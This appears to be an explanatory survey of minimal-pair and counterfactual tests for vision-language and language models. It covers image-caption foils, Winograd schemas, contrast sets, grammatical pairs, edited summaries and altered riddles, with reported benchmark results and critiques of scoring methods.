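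All 22 encoders did worse on swapped colours than on replaced ones, by 16 to 36 percentage points. Materials showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. This is strong evidence that dual encoders detect which colours are present better than which objects have them. DreamLIP was the only encoder to score above 5.8% on swapped colours. Its training data pairs each image with several short captions drawn from a detailed description, which may have helped it learn which attributes belong to which objects.

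Delisle and Perona go further and interpret scores far below 16.7% as a sign that encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours, but an encoder can score that low without any such preference. An encoder that registers every word but ignores word order gives the two captions in a swap the same vector, so both captions score highest with the same image, or the two images tie. Either way the item fails, so the encoder's group score is 0%.

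### When a group score falls below chance

An encoder can also fail the group test after registering the edit correctly. Suppose it gives these invented scores:

| | Base caption | Foil caption |
|---|---|---|
| **Base image** | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| **Foil image** | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption, so the item passes from image to text. But the base caption scores higher with the foil image (0.33) than with its own image (0.30), so the item fails from text to image and therefore fails the group test. The matching pairs still add up to more than the mismatched pairs (0.64 against 0.62), so the scores contain information about the edit. The item fails because the encoder scores the foil image higher with either caption, and this difference is larger than the effect of matching the caption to the image.

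Three quantities separate these influences. Let $a$ be half the difference between the two images' average scores, $b$ half the difference between the two captions' average scores, and $g$ half the difference between the average of the matching pairs and the average of the mismatched pairs. Each of the four scores is then the overall average plus or minus $a$, $b$ and $g$. An item passes

- from image to text if $g>|b|$,
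- from text to image if $g>|a|$,
- the group test if $g$ is larger than both.

In the example, the overall average is 0.315, $a$ is 0.02, $b$ is 0 and $g$ is 0.005. The scores favour the right matching when $g$ is positive, but the group test also requires $g$ to exceed any general preference for an image or a caption.

The chance level of 1/6 assumes that the model has no preference for particular words and that every ranking of the four scores is equally likely. In practice, such preferences can be strong. What's Up is an older test of spatial words in images of two objects. When CLIP chose between "on" and "under", it was right for 92.2% of the images where "on" was correct but only 22.3% of those where "under" was correct. Over all the prepositions, it chose the right caption 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, yet its group score was 1.2%. A model with strong preferences for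 certain words and almost no information about the change can therefore score far below chance.

Zhu and colleagues propose comparing the sums instead, so that an item passes if

$$s(c_1,i_1)+s(c_2,i_2)>s(c_1,i_2)+s(c_2,i_1).$$

This is the same as requiring $g>0$, and the chance level is 1/2. On Winoground, the sum test raised the score of SigLIP-B16, a dual encoder, from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1's from 69.75% to 91.38%. SigLIP's 67% is only about what a model would score if it could solve a third of the items and guessed on the rest.

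Zhu and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1's result as the first to exceed the human score of 85.5% on Winoground. But the human score comes from the stricter group test. People might also score higher on the sum test, which helps the model by assuming that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images.

An image search has no such guarantee. In the invented example, searching with the base caption would return the foil image first. CompoSET's group scores are therefore good evidence that dual encoders are unreliable for finding an image by one small detail, but weaker evidence that the encoders failed to register the detail. Running the sum test on CompoSET would show whether the mismatched pairs have the higher sum in more than half of the items, as they would if the encoders really tended to score wrong assignments higher.

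The sum test is also closely related to how Le and colleagues selected images. When CLIP's vectors have length 1, the numerator of the directional similarity formula equals the sum for the matching pairs minus the sum for the mismatched pairs, so the program favoured pairs that CLIP already matched correctly by this measure. Le and colleagues left CLIP out of their main retrieval comparison because they had used it to help choose the images.

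### Longer captions and harder scenes

Each CompoSET pair has short, medium and long captions. A short caption might be "a red metal tin", while a long one also describes a terracotta pot, a sculpture garden and the cart the tin stands on. The edited phrase is the same at every length, but the share of caption tokens that differ falls from 38% in short captions to 9% in long ones.

Most encoders lost two or three points of group score with the longer captions. SigLIP 2 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%, while DreamLIP stayed almost level (13.1% and 13.7%). The long captions fit within CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, so the encoders received the whole text. The loss is small given that the changed phrase's share of the caption is about a quarter of what it was in the short captions.

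Delisle and Perona had many edits of each scene, so they could also examine whether an encoder failed because the scene was difficult or because the edit was. For each image, they calculated a margin, the score of the right caption minus the score of the wrong one. A low average margin across a scene's edits means the whole scene is hard for the encoder. A large spread in those margins means the encoder handles some edits much better than others.

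For each encoder, they labelled the quarter of scenes with the lowest averages "scene-hard" and the quarter with the largest spreads "edit-hard". Both labels applied in 4.7% of cases, compared with the 6.25% expected if the labels were unrelated, so these are largely separate problems. Seventeen of the 80 scenes were scene-hard for at least half of the encoders.

The type of edit alone explained only 3.7% of the variation in margins, and the combination of edit type and scene explained a further 16%. A change of colour may be easy to match in one scene and hard in another. A test with only one edit per scene can't separate these effects, so drawing conclusions about colour or position from a few such items is risky.

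### Results for generative models

Delisle and Perona tested three commercial generative models on 200 pairs. The models chose between two captions for an image, or between two images for a caption. The order of the options had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct image 76.5% of the time when that image came first and 30.0% when it came second. The researchers therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, shown here in percent.

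| Model | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 47.0 | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

With 200 pairs, sampling error alone puts Claude Sonnet 4.6's score between about 36% and 49%. Its result is still about three times that of the best dual encoder. Newer models have since replaced all three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the captions.

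The chance level of 16.7% doesn't apply to these models, because it assumes that both directions share the same four scores, and these models give a separate answer for each choice. A model that guessed four answers independently would get all of them right one time in 16, or 6.25%. The results of 12% and 13% are therefore not clearly worse than guessing, though lower than the best dual encoder's score.

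The scoring method matters even more for some open models. When the researchers scored captions by their probability, Qwen2-VL passed 36.5% of items from image to text but only 0.5% from text to image. Some images make almost any caption more probable, so comparing a caption's probability across images partly measures this effect instead of how well the caption matches each image. The preference for the foil image in the invented example is the same problem.

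### Synthetic images and human checks

All of CompoSET's images come from one generator, so the results may not carry over to photographs. Every foil image has also been through an extra round of editing, which might leave traces that make an encoder score one image of a pair higher regardless of the caption. Edits to actions, poses and roles change more of the image than other edits do, averaging 21% to 31% of pixels.

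Only one person reviewed the pairs, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. As a partial check, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for unintended changes in 300 pairs, and confirmed them in two. This check could miss changes the model didn't detect. No other people took the test, so there is no human score to show how many pairs are ambiguous. In COCO-Counterfactuals, made with an older generator, people matched only 73% of images to the intended caption.

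*MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check for 2,000 image pairs. The researchers started with real photographs and used an image generator to change one object, attribute, number or position. Two annotators rated each pair independently, and the researchers kept only the pairs that both rated excellent. Unlike CompoSET's task, MinCU's requires a model to describe the change and mark its location in both images. Even the strongest commercial models struggled, and most models tested could not reliably do both.

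## Changing one word in text alone

A one-word edit can test a language model without any image. The edit changes the correct answer to a question about the text, so the model's answer should change too.

### Winograd schemas

The best-known test of this kind takes its name from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The word "they" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such sentence pairs, which he called Winograd schemas, to test machine understanding.

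According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), both sentences in a Winograd schema must read naturally, and simple word associations must not give away the answer. A sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast breaks the second rule, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

The test presents one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and the model must identify what the pronoun refers to. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right for exactly one of them and its expected score is 50%. If the test required correct answers to both sentences, such a rule would score zero.

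In a 2016 competition, no system did much better than chance. By November 2019, one had reached 90.1% on a standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the schemas doesn't show an ability to reason with common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in 2011, warning that researchers would find clever brute-force methods for this one type of sentence.

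A larger successor, WinoGrande, has about 44,000 problems written by online workers, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Its creators used an algorithm to remove items that a model could solve by word association. Only some of the sentences come in pairs, and the sentences in a pair may differ by more than one word. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues tested recent models on the English test set in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%, about the same as the 94% reported for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.6%, and GPT-5, with its step-by-step thinking turned off, scored 83.5%. Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 55.5%.

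Scores have little room left to rise. The researchers found that 89 of the 1,767 items were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. A model that guessed on those items and answered the rest correctly would score about 97.5%.

High scores may also depend on familiar wording. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded WinoGrande sentences so that the blank came last, and every model tested did worse. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 original Winograd sentences. Many of those sentences have been online for years, and one large collection of training text contains 58.2% of them. Memorisation is also a problem for edited versions of well-known puzzles.

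The rewording also changed how the researchers scored the models, which could account for part of the drop. For the original sentences, they filled the blank with each option and compared the probabilities of the words that followed, which were the same both times. For the reworded sentences, they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, which gives a common noun an advantage over a rare one.

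### Film reviews and inference pairs

Winograd schemas are slow to write. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour. Editing texts that already have labels is easier. Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 film reviews, had two people revise each one to reverse its verdict, and kept one of the revisions. Many edits involved more than one word, such as changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

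The table shows the percentage of reviews that two kinds of classifier labelled correctly. The simple classifier, a support vector machine, weighs individual words without regard to their order. The other, BERT, is a masked language model from 2018 that the researchers trained further on the reviews.

| Training reviews | Simple, original reviews | Simple, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
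|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

After training on original reviews, the simple classifier did no better than guessing on revised ones. It had learned to treat words such as "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Revisers had no reason to change those words, so in the revised reviews the words suggested the wrong label. Training on both versions removed this clue, because each word then occurred about equally often with both labels.

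The researchers also edited 2,500 natural language inference pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to produce each of the other two labels. After training on 500,000 ordinary pairs, BERT correctly labeled 90.4% of the original test pairs. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% on pairs with an edited hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise.

A baseline given only the hypotheses helps to explain the larger drop. It labeled 69.0% of the original pairs correctly, which means that the wording of a hypothesis often predicts its label. On pairs with a revised premise, it scored 15.4%, below the 34.6% that always choosing the most common label would have scored. The edit had changed the correct label but not the hypothesis, so the wording still predicted the old label.

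### Contrast sets for ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues asked researchers who knew each dataset well to edit its test items. Each edit took one to three minutes in most cases. The editors avoided consulting a model while editing so that the edits wouldn't be tailored to one model's mistakes. The researchers then tested one of the best models at the time for each dataset.

*Consistency* is the percentage of contrast sets in which a model gets the original item and every edited version right. The other columns give each dataset's usual measure, from 0 to 100.

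| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Verdict of a film review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Statements about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
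| MATRES | Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref | Whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English | Grammatical structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | Timing and frequency of events | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited items weren't simply harder for everyone.

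Consistency scores need more careful interpretation, because getting several answers right is harder than getting one right. Each IMDb set pairs an original review with one edited version. If errors on the two were independent, the model would get both right in 0.938 × 0.842, or about 79%, of sets. It got both right in 77.8%, which is close to what the two accuracies alone would produce.

One example from the test of grammatical structure is "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks. If "great urgency" replaces "local US commanders", the phrase describes the demanding. Independent errors would give a consistency of about 30%, but the model scored only 17.3%. It tended to analyse both versions in the same way, which guarantees at least one mistake. On BoolQ, the model got 59% of sets fully correct, while independent errors would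 give about 16%, assuming five edits per set, which is close to the actual average. Its mistakes were probably concentrated in a few difficult passages.

All these models date from 2020 or earlier. There seems to be no comparable retest of the ten collections with leading models from 2025 or 2026, and newer models may have seen the published edits in training. A gap still appears in recent work on smaller tasks. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which covers opinions about particular aspects of a product or service, reports that a model trained on ordinary data was right on 87.2% of standard test items but scored 62.8% on counterfactual pairs.

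### The local decision boundary

A classifier in effect divides all possible texts into regions, one for each label, and the border between regions is its *decision boundary*. An ordinary test set checks this boundary only around texts that resemble the training data, because the two sets usually come from the same source and have the same gaps.

In SNLI, which Kaushik and colleagues used for their inference pairs, "cat" almost never appears when the label is entailment. A model could learn that a hypothesis containing "cat" never follows from its premise, and the ordinary test set would rarely expose the mistake. Suppose the premise is "A kitten sleeps on a sofa" and the hypothesis is "A dog is on the sofa". Changing "dog" to "cat" changes the label from contradiction to entailment, but a model that relies on the shortcut still answers "contradiction". The two texts are close together on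 opposite sides of the correct decision boundary, so the error shows that the model's boundary is wrong in that area.

The main objection is that the editors decide which part of the boundary to test. When two people followed the same instructions to revise the same film review for Kaushik and colleagues, the positions that both changed made up, on average, only 25.5% of the positions that either changed, so they produced quite different tests.

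Editors also make some kinds of change more often than others. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted the edits to Kaushik and colleagues' inference pairs. They counted 2,760 replacements of a short phrase, 344 changes to a number or quantity, and 200 to a negation. An overall score on such a collection is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles negation. Edited texts are sometimes less natural than the originals. BERT could tell original film reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

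### Training on edited texts

Kaushik and colleagues also found that edited reviews made useful training data. They trained one BERT model on about 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, and another on the same number of ordinary reviews. The model trained with edited reviews was more accurate on Amazon reviews (85.1% versus 80.0%), Twitter posts (82.9% versus 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% versus 85.3%). Most of the other classifiers improved too.

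The benefit did not extend to natural language inference. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained the language model RoBERTa on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and edited pairs. On pairs from other sources, it did no better than a model trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. It did do better than a model trained on only the 1,700 originals, so adding the edits helped. But edits take people about as long to write as new examples, and they add less variety. The edited collection had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary collection of the same size.

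Joshi and He explain how edits can even do harm. Suppose a premise says that two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Every other word now occurs once with each label, so a simple word-counting model learns to use only the verb. It will then miss a change from "two" to "three".

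They found a similar effect in RoBERTa. Compared with ordinary training data, training on pairs whose edits inserted words raised accuracy on insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered accuracy on negation edits from 69.3% to 55.0%. Including more kinds of edit, without adding examples, improved accuracy on inference pairs from other sources.

They also analysed a simplified linear model in which several features are relevant to the label but the edits change only some of them. Training on these edits leads the model to treat the unedited features as irrelevant. Under their assumptions, this gives a larger error than training without edits if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

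In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites with more varied language. In some settings, sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on minimal edits written by people. This suggests that keeping changes small, which makes a test easier to interpret, can be a disadvantage in training.

Recent results still vary, now mostly with edits written by programs:

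- In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, the best set of generated edits raised the score on counterfactual pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but accuracy on standard items only from 87.2% to 88.4%.
- *Macro* (2026) reports that its own edits improved accuracy on two multilingual classification datasets, while those from a simpler method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.
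- *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that training on edits generally helped a topic classifier handle human-edited texts, but made a model for English natural language inference worse at this.

Most of this research concerns fairly small classifiers. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), few studies have used edited texts to fine-tune large language models.

### Grammatical minimal pairs

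Another kind of one-word test measures whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. *BLiMP* (2019) is a standard collection of such sentence pairs for English. It covers 12 areas of grammar with 67 types of pair and 1,000 pairs of each type. Linguists wrote templates, a program filled them in, and people checked the results. One pair is "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores".

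The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Consider the pair "The dogs near the tree bark." and "The dogs near the tree barks." The verb should agree with "dogs", although the singular "tree" stands next to it. With invented probabilities, the calculation goes as follows:

| | "bark" sentence | "barks" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verb | 1/32 (5 bits) | 1/128 (7 bits) |
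| Probability of the full stop after it | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| Product | 1/128 (7 bits) | 1/256 (8 bits) |

The first five words are identical, so they multiply both sentences' probabilities by the same factor and don't affect the comparison. The grammatical sentence is twice as probable, so the model passes.

The result can depend on the scoring rule. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) averages the log-probability over the tokens. Suppose the first five words are one token each and have a total surprisal of 20 bits, and the model splits "barks" into "bark" and "s". The grammatical sentence then averages 27/7, or about 3.9 bits per token, and the ungrammatical one 28/8, or 3.5. The model now fails, although its probabilities haven't changed. Averaging corrects for differences in sentence length, but here it gives the ungrammatical sentence the better score because that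 sentence has an extra token.

Preferring one sentence is also different from judging the other ungrammatical. Comparing two sentences, like ranking two captions, requires no threshold. A model can prefer the right sentence by a tiny margin while giving both a very low probability, as it might if the subject matter were strange. A model that passes this comparison could still fail an explicit question such as "Is this sentence grammatical?", because it would have to understand the question, set a threshold and turn whatever it has learned about agreement into an answer.

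WinoGrande provides some indirect evidence of this difference. In preliminary experiments, Gevers and colleagues found that open models did better when scored by probability than when prompted for an answer.

The templates limit what a high score on BLiMP means. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. The leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published BLiMP scores. The standard method needs the probability a model assigns to a complete sentence supplied by the tester, and commercial chat services usually don't provide that probability.

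### Negation

As with captions, a model can learn to treat "no" or "not" as a clue to the answer. In SNLI, words such as "no" and "never" are strongly associated with contradiction. Training on edited data may not weaken this association, because the edits can repeat it. When Kaushik and colleagues' revisers changed a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often.

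Huang and colleagues tested the effect with hypotheses that ended in "and false is not true", which adds a negation without changing whether the hypothesis follows. RoBERTa did worse on these items after training on the edited pairs than after training on ordinary pairs, or even on the 1,700 originals alone. Joshi and He also found that the edited data strengthened the bias.

A test of negation has to vary the premise as well as the hypothesis. If the premise is "The man is wearing glasses", a model can correctly classify both "The man has glasses" and "The man has no glasses" by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "no" and "entailment" otherwise. If the premise is "The man has no glasses", the same rule gets both wrong. Adding the second premise is the text equivalent of adding a second image that makes the foil true.

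Recent evidence on negation in text alone is limited. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of trick questions that test common sense, has a category for negation and exceptions. Models averaged 60.8% in this category, with scores ranging from 47% for GPT-5.4 with extended thinking to 73% for the older and smaller GPT-4o Mini. The questions aren't minimal pairs, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a model missed the negation. The category may also be very small, since each model's reported score matches a multiple of 1/15 after rounding.

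### Summaries with a small factual error

A summary can serve as a foil if an edit makes it inconsistent with the document it summarises. In SummEdits, a 2023 benchmark, a language model makes such edits, and other models judge whether each summary is consistent with its document. GPT-4 was right 82.4% of the time.

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) argue in *SummExecEdit* that many of these edits are too easy to spot because the editing model rewrites the whole summary and makes several obvious changes. For example, in a summary about Shakespeare's Coriolanus, "friends" became "foes" and "maintain contact" became "sever contact". In their alternative, an *executable edit*, the model names one passage to replace, writes the replacement and explains the error. A program then replaces only that passage.

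A pilot study measured the share of edits that were small, actually false, hard to spot and well explained. Executable edits raised this share from 30% to 49% with Claude 3 Opus as the editor, and from 21% to 44% with GPT-4 Turbo.

The final benchmark has 2,121 inconsistent summaries and 2,120 consistent ones. The researchers removed edits they considered trivial, such as those that only changed a date or number or substituted an antonym, so the benchmark leaves out many of the simplest one-word changes. These are some of the results, in percent. The figures for consistent summaries can be calculated from the other two detection scores because the two halves are almost equal in size.

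| Model | All summaries | Consistent summaries accepted | Inconsistent summaries rejected | Detection and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74 | 94 | 54 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 74 | 73 | 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73 | 73 | 73 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71 | 75 | 67 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 20 | 87 | 27 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had nearly the same overall accuracy, but Claude missed almost half of the errors, while GPT-4o raised far more false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B rejected most of the inconsistent summaries only because it rejected most summaries, consistent or not.

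In the last column, a model gets credit only if it rejects an inconsistent summary and explains the error, with half credit for a partly correct explanation. Among 350 explanations that were wrong or only partly right, 45.4% attributed the inconsistency to an unrelated part of the summary or document. A model can therefore reject an edited summary without noticing the edit.

The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the results don't show how well current models do. Newer models in the study weren't always better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 69%, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 71%. The consistent summaries come from SummEdits and the inconsistent ones come from the new method, so a difference in style could help a model tell them apart.

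Some edits may not be errors. In one example, "an enemy to the people and his country" becomes "a traitor". Thorat and colleagues count this as false because "traitor" is more severe, but many readers would accept it. In the pilot study, about 6% to 8% of the confined executable edits by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not make the summary false. In the final benchmark, every model accepted the same 60 summaries labelled inconsistent. The researchers attribute these misses to unsupported details, faulty inferences and subtle shifts in meaning, though a few of the 60 may be true.

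## Altered versions of familiar questions and puzzles

A language model can also miss a changed word because the rest of the text resembles something common in its training data, and so give the answer to the familiar version. Researchers study this mistake by altering famous questions and riddles, since most contrast sets start from texts that few people know. Psychologists have studied a similar mistake in people since 1981.

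### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", people often answer "two", even if they know that the story is about Noah. This failure to notice a single changed word is called the *Moses illusion*. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson. On four questions of this kind, people who knew the facts gave the tempting answer 52.3% of the time. The rate fell to 26.5% when they judged statements as true or false instead. More people missed the error when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and nobody missed it when the name was "Nixon".

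Speckmann and Unkelbach gave students 20 altered questions mixed with 20 ordinary ones and listed "can't say" among the answers. The students still chose the tempting answer to 49% of the altered questions. In a later experiment, the researchers paid one group 30 cents for each right answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one. That group gave an average of 8.1 tempting answers out of 20, compared with 9.6 in a group without payments.

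Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review earlier experiments that tested several explanations:

- **People notice the error but politely ignore it.** If so, reporting errors should be easier than ignoring them. In fact, people were faster and more accurate when told to ignore them.
- **People don't take in the wrong word.** If so, they should spend less time on "Moses" when they miss the error. They spent at least as long on it.
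- **People fail to recall the relevant facts.** Studying the facts beforehand made people better at answering the questions but no better at detecting the errors.

The remaining explanation was *partial matching*, in which "Moses" is similar enough to "Noah" for the question to match the remembered story. The case against the politeness explanation is the weakest. Speckmann and Unkelbach point out that this case assumes people fully follow their instructions, and that making people suspicious reduces the illusion.

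A lower illusion rate doesn't necessarily mean better detection. Kamas and colleagues had students study the facts with one word in capitals. Students later missed 24% of the errors if the capitals had marked the name ("NOAH") and 33% if they had marked the answer ("TWO"). But accuracy on unaltered questions was also lower when the name had been capitalized, at 90% compared with 94%. The researchers conclude that capitalizing the name made students more willing to call any question faulty. This experiment alone is weak support for that conclusion, because with 27 students neither the change in willingness nor the change in detection ability was statistically significant. *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* reports a similar trade-off with a hard-to-read font.

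### Moses questions for language models

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave two early chatbots questions in which one word was sometimes wrong. One question called the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat in one version and a mouse in another. The instructions explained such errors with an example and told the models to reply "wrong" if they found one. ChatGPT replied "wrong" to 13% of the questions where the wrong word was similar to the correct one and 17% of those where it was less similar. Vicuna, a smaller open model, did so for about 2% of each.

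The researchers describe the small difference in ChatGPT's results between similar and less similar words as humanlike, but the difference was no longer significant when they left out the examples used in earlier research. More importantly, ChatGPT missed more than 80% of the errors despite the warning.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*. They had assistants write 50 new questions so that models couldn't have seen them in training. On these questions, 64% of people gave the tempting answer. GPT-3 made humanlike mistakes, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided them. The two studies used different questions and instructions, which may explain why they disagree about ChatGPT. Some of the new questions, such as one asking where whales have their gills, weren't one-word edits of anything familiar.

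A wrong answer to a question like this may only mean that the model doesn't know the fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose checking this by rewording the question without adding hints. If any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, they call the original mistake a *semantic illusion*, because the knowledge was available. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a *confabulation*. The classification became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. Because one right answer is enough, a lucky guess could cause a mistake to be classified as a semantic illusion.

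### Riddles with the trick removed

The Moses question rests on a false assumption, so the best response is to object, but an altered riddle can have a valid new answer. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday.

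Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet for *The Riddle Riddle* and rewrote each one to remove the trick. The rewritten versions, which they call "riddle riddles", resemble the originals but are meant literally. Counting whole words, nine of the 30 pairs differ by one word, six by two, and the other 15 by more. For example, the riddle about something with cities but no houses (a map) becomes a description of something with cities, houses, forests, trees, water and fish.

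Nine models answered each item ten times with extended reasoning turned off. The researchers prompted them for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model graded the responses, and its grades closely matched a human grader's on a sample. Alternative answers also counted as correct if the researchers considered them logically valid.

The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The "recalled" column gives the share of riddles that a model completed almost exactly. All figures are percentages.

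| | Riddles recalled | Real riddles correct | Look-alikes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
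| People | – | 50.5 | 80.5 |

On average, the models correctly answered 84.9% of real riddles and 50.7% of look-alikes. Of their errors on look-alikes, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the real ones (rank correlation of 0.88). In a comparison of individual riddles, when a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the look-alike were 0.76 times as high. For a model with an even chance on both, the chance of success would change to about 59% on the riddle and 43% on the look-alike. General ability can't easily explain this, since it should help with both versions.

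Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved more than twice as many look-alikes, so memorising a riddle doesn't necessarily make a model fail on its look-alike.

The 100 human participants did better on look-alikes than on real riddles, partly because they tended to read questions literally, which helps on look-alikes but hurts on most riddles. They still adapted to the type of question, looking for a trick in 63.3% of riddles and 11.6% of look-alikes. The models did so in 82.7% and 49.7%.

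The comparison between people and models is also uneven. The researchers excluded human answers to riddles that the person already knew, so people were unlikely to be misled by remembering the original. Each person also answered three real riddles and three look-alikes in one sitting and could have guessed that some questions had no trick, while the models saw each item separately. Testing people who know the original riddles would be fairer.

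Some altered puzzles still allow the original answer. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version changes three fish to four, and the answer key accepts only the answer that there are four people. But three people could also have one fish each, with one left over.

### Altered logic puzzles

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles by hand, changing numbers, conditions or other details so that the answer would be different. They don't report how many words each change involved, and several of their examples change more than one word. They call it *phantom recall* when a model gives a memorised solution that no longer fits.

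The leading models were close to perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The researchers compared o3, which uses extended reasoning, with GPT-4o, which doesn't. Of the puzzles that only one of the two solved, o3 solved 48 and GPT-4o solved 3. Reasoning probably helped, but the two models also differ in other ways.

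In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between three rooms. In the usual version, the lions in the third room haven't eaten for three years, so they must be dead. In the altered version, they haven't eaten for three days, and the fire in the first room is now in a fireplace. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all still chose the lions, and one explained that lions unfed for three days "would be dead". The expected answer was the room with the fireplace, though its description in the puzzle is rather garbled.

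To study the kinds of error, the researchers divided 50 solutions by five smaller open models into steps. About half of the steps were logically sound, and 25% to 35% reached a wrong conclusion. They also classified what was wrong with the faulty premises:

| Problem with the premise | Share of faulty premises |
|---|---|
| Too little evidence for the conclusion | 24–27% |
| An assumption that the puzzle doesn't support | 21–23% |
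| A distorted or invented clue | 18–22% |
| An error carried over from an earlier step | 17–20% |
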